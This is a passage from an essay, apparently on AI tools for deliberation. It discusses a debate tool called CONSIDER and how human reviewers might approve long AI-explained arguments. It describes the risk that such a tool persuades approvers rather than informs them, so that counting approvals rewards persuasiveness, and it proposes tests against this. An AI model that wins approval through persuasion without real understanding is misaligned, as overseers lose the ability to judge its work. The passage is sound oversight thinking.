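The reason for building an opponent in CONSIDER comes from Mill. The other side may be right, or partly right, and even if it is entirely wrong, answering it helps a person understand her own view better. CONSIDER therefore doesn't aim to bring anyone to the middle. It tries to spare users the social consequences of arguing about abortion or immigration with somebody they know.

A fast community could use such a tool to explain a long argument to the people who have to approve it, and many of them might understand in an afternoon what would otherwise take a month of reading. But the tool could also persuade them to approve the argument without helping them understand it. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues describe a person who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of attitudes to immigration after a short chat with an AI. She may have reconsidered, been tired, or deferred to something that sounded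 authoritative, and the scale can't distinguish between these. If the designer judges the tool by counting approvals, a more persuasive system will look like a better one.

She can give reviewers tests that they can't pass just by agreeing. She might ask them to state the best objection to the argument they just approved, or give some of them a version with a broken step and see whether they notice. She could also have two systems argue opposite sides, and compare the reviewers' verdicts with those of people who read the arguments without talking to either system. These tests take time that the tool was supposed to save.

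Even a very good tool leaves most of the gap. If it helps a citizens' jury do ten years of deliberation in one, a community at k = 1,000 still does a hundred times as much in the same time. The jury could closely examine only a small part of that work. It would do well to choose the premises on which most of the conclusions depend, and to find them without relying only on the system's own summary.
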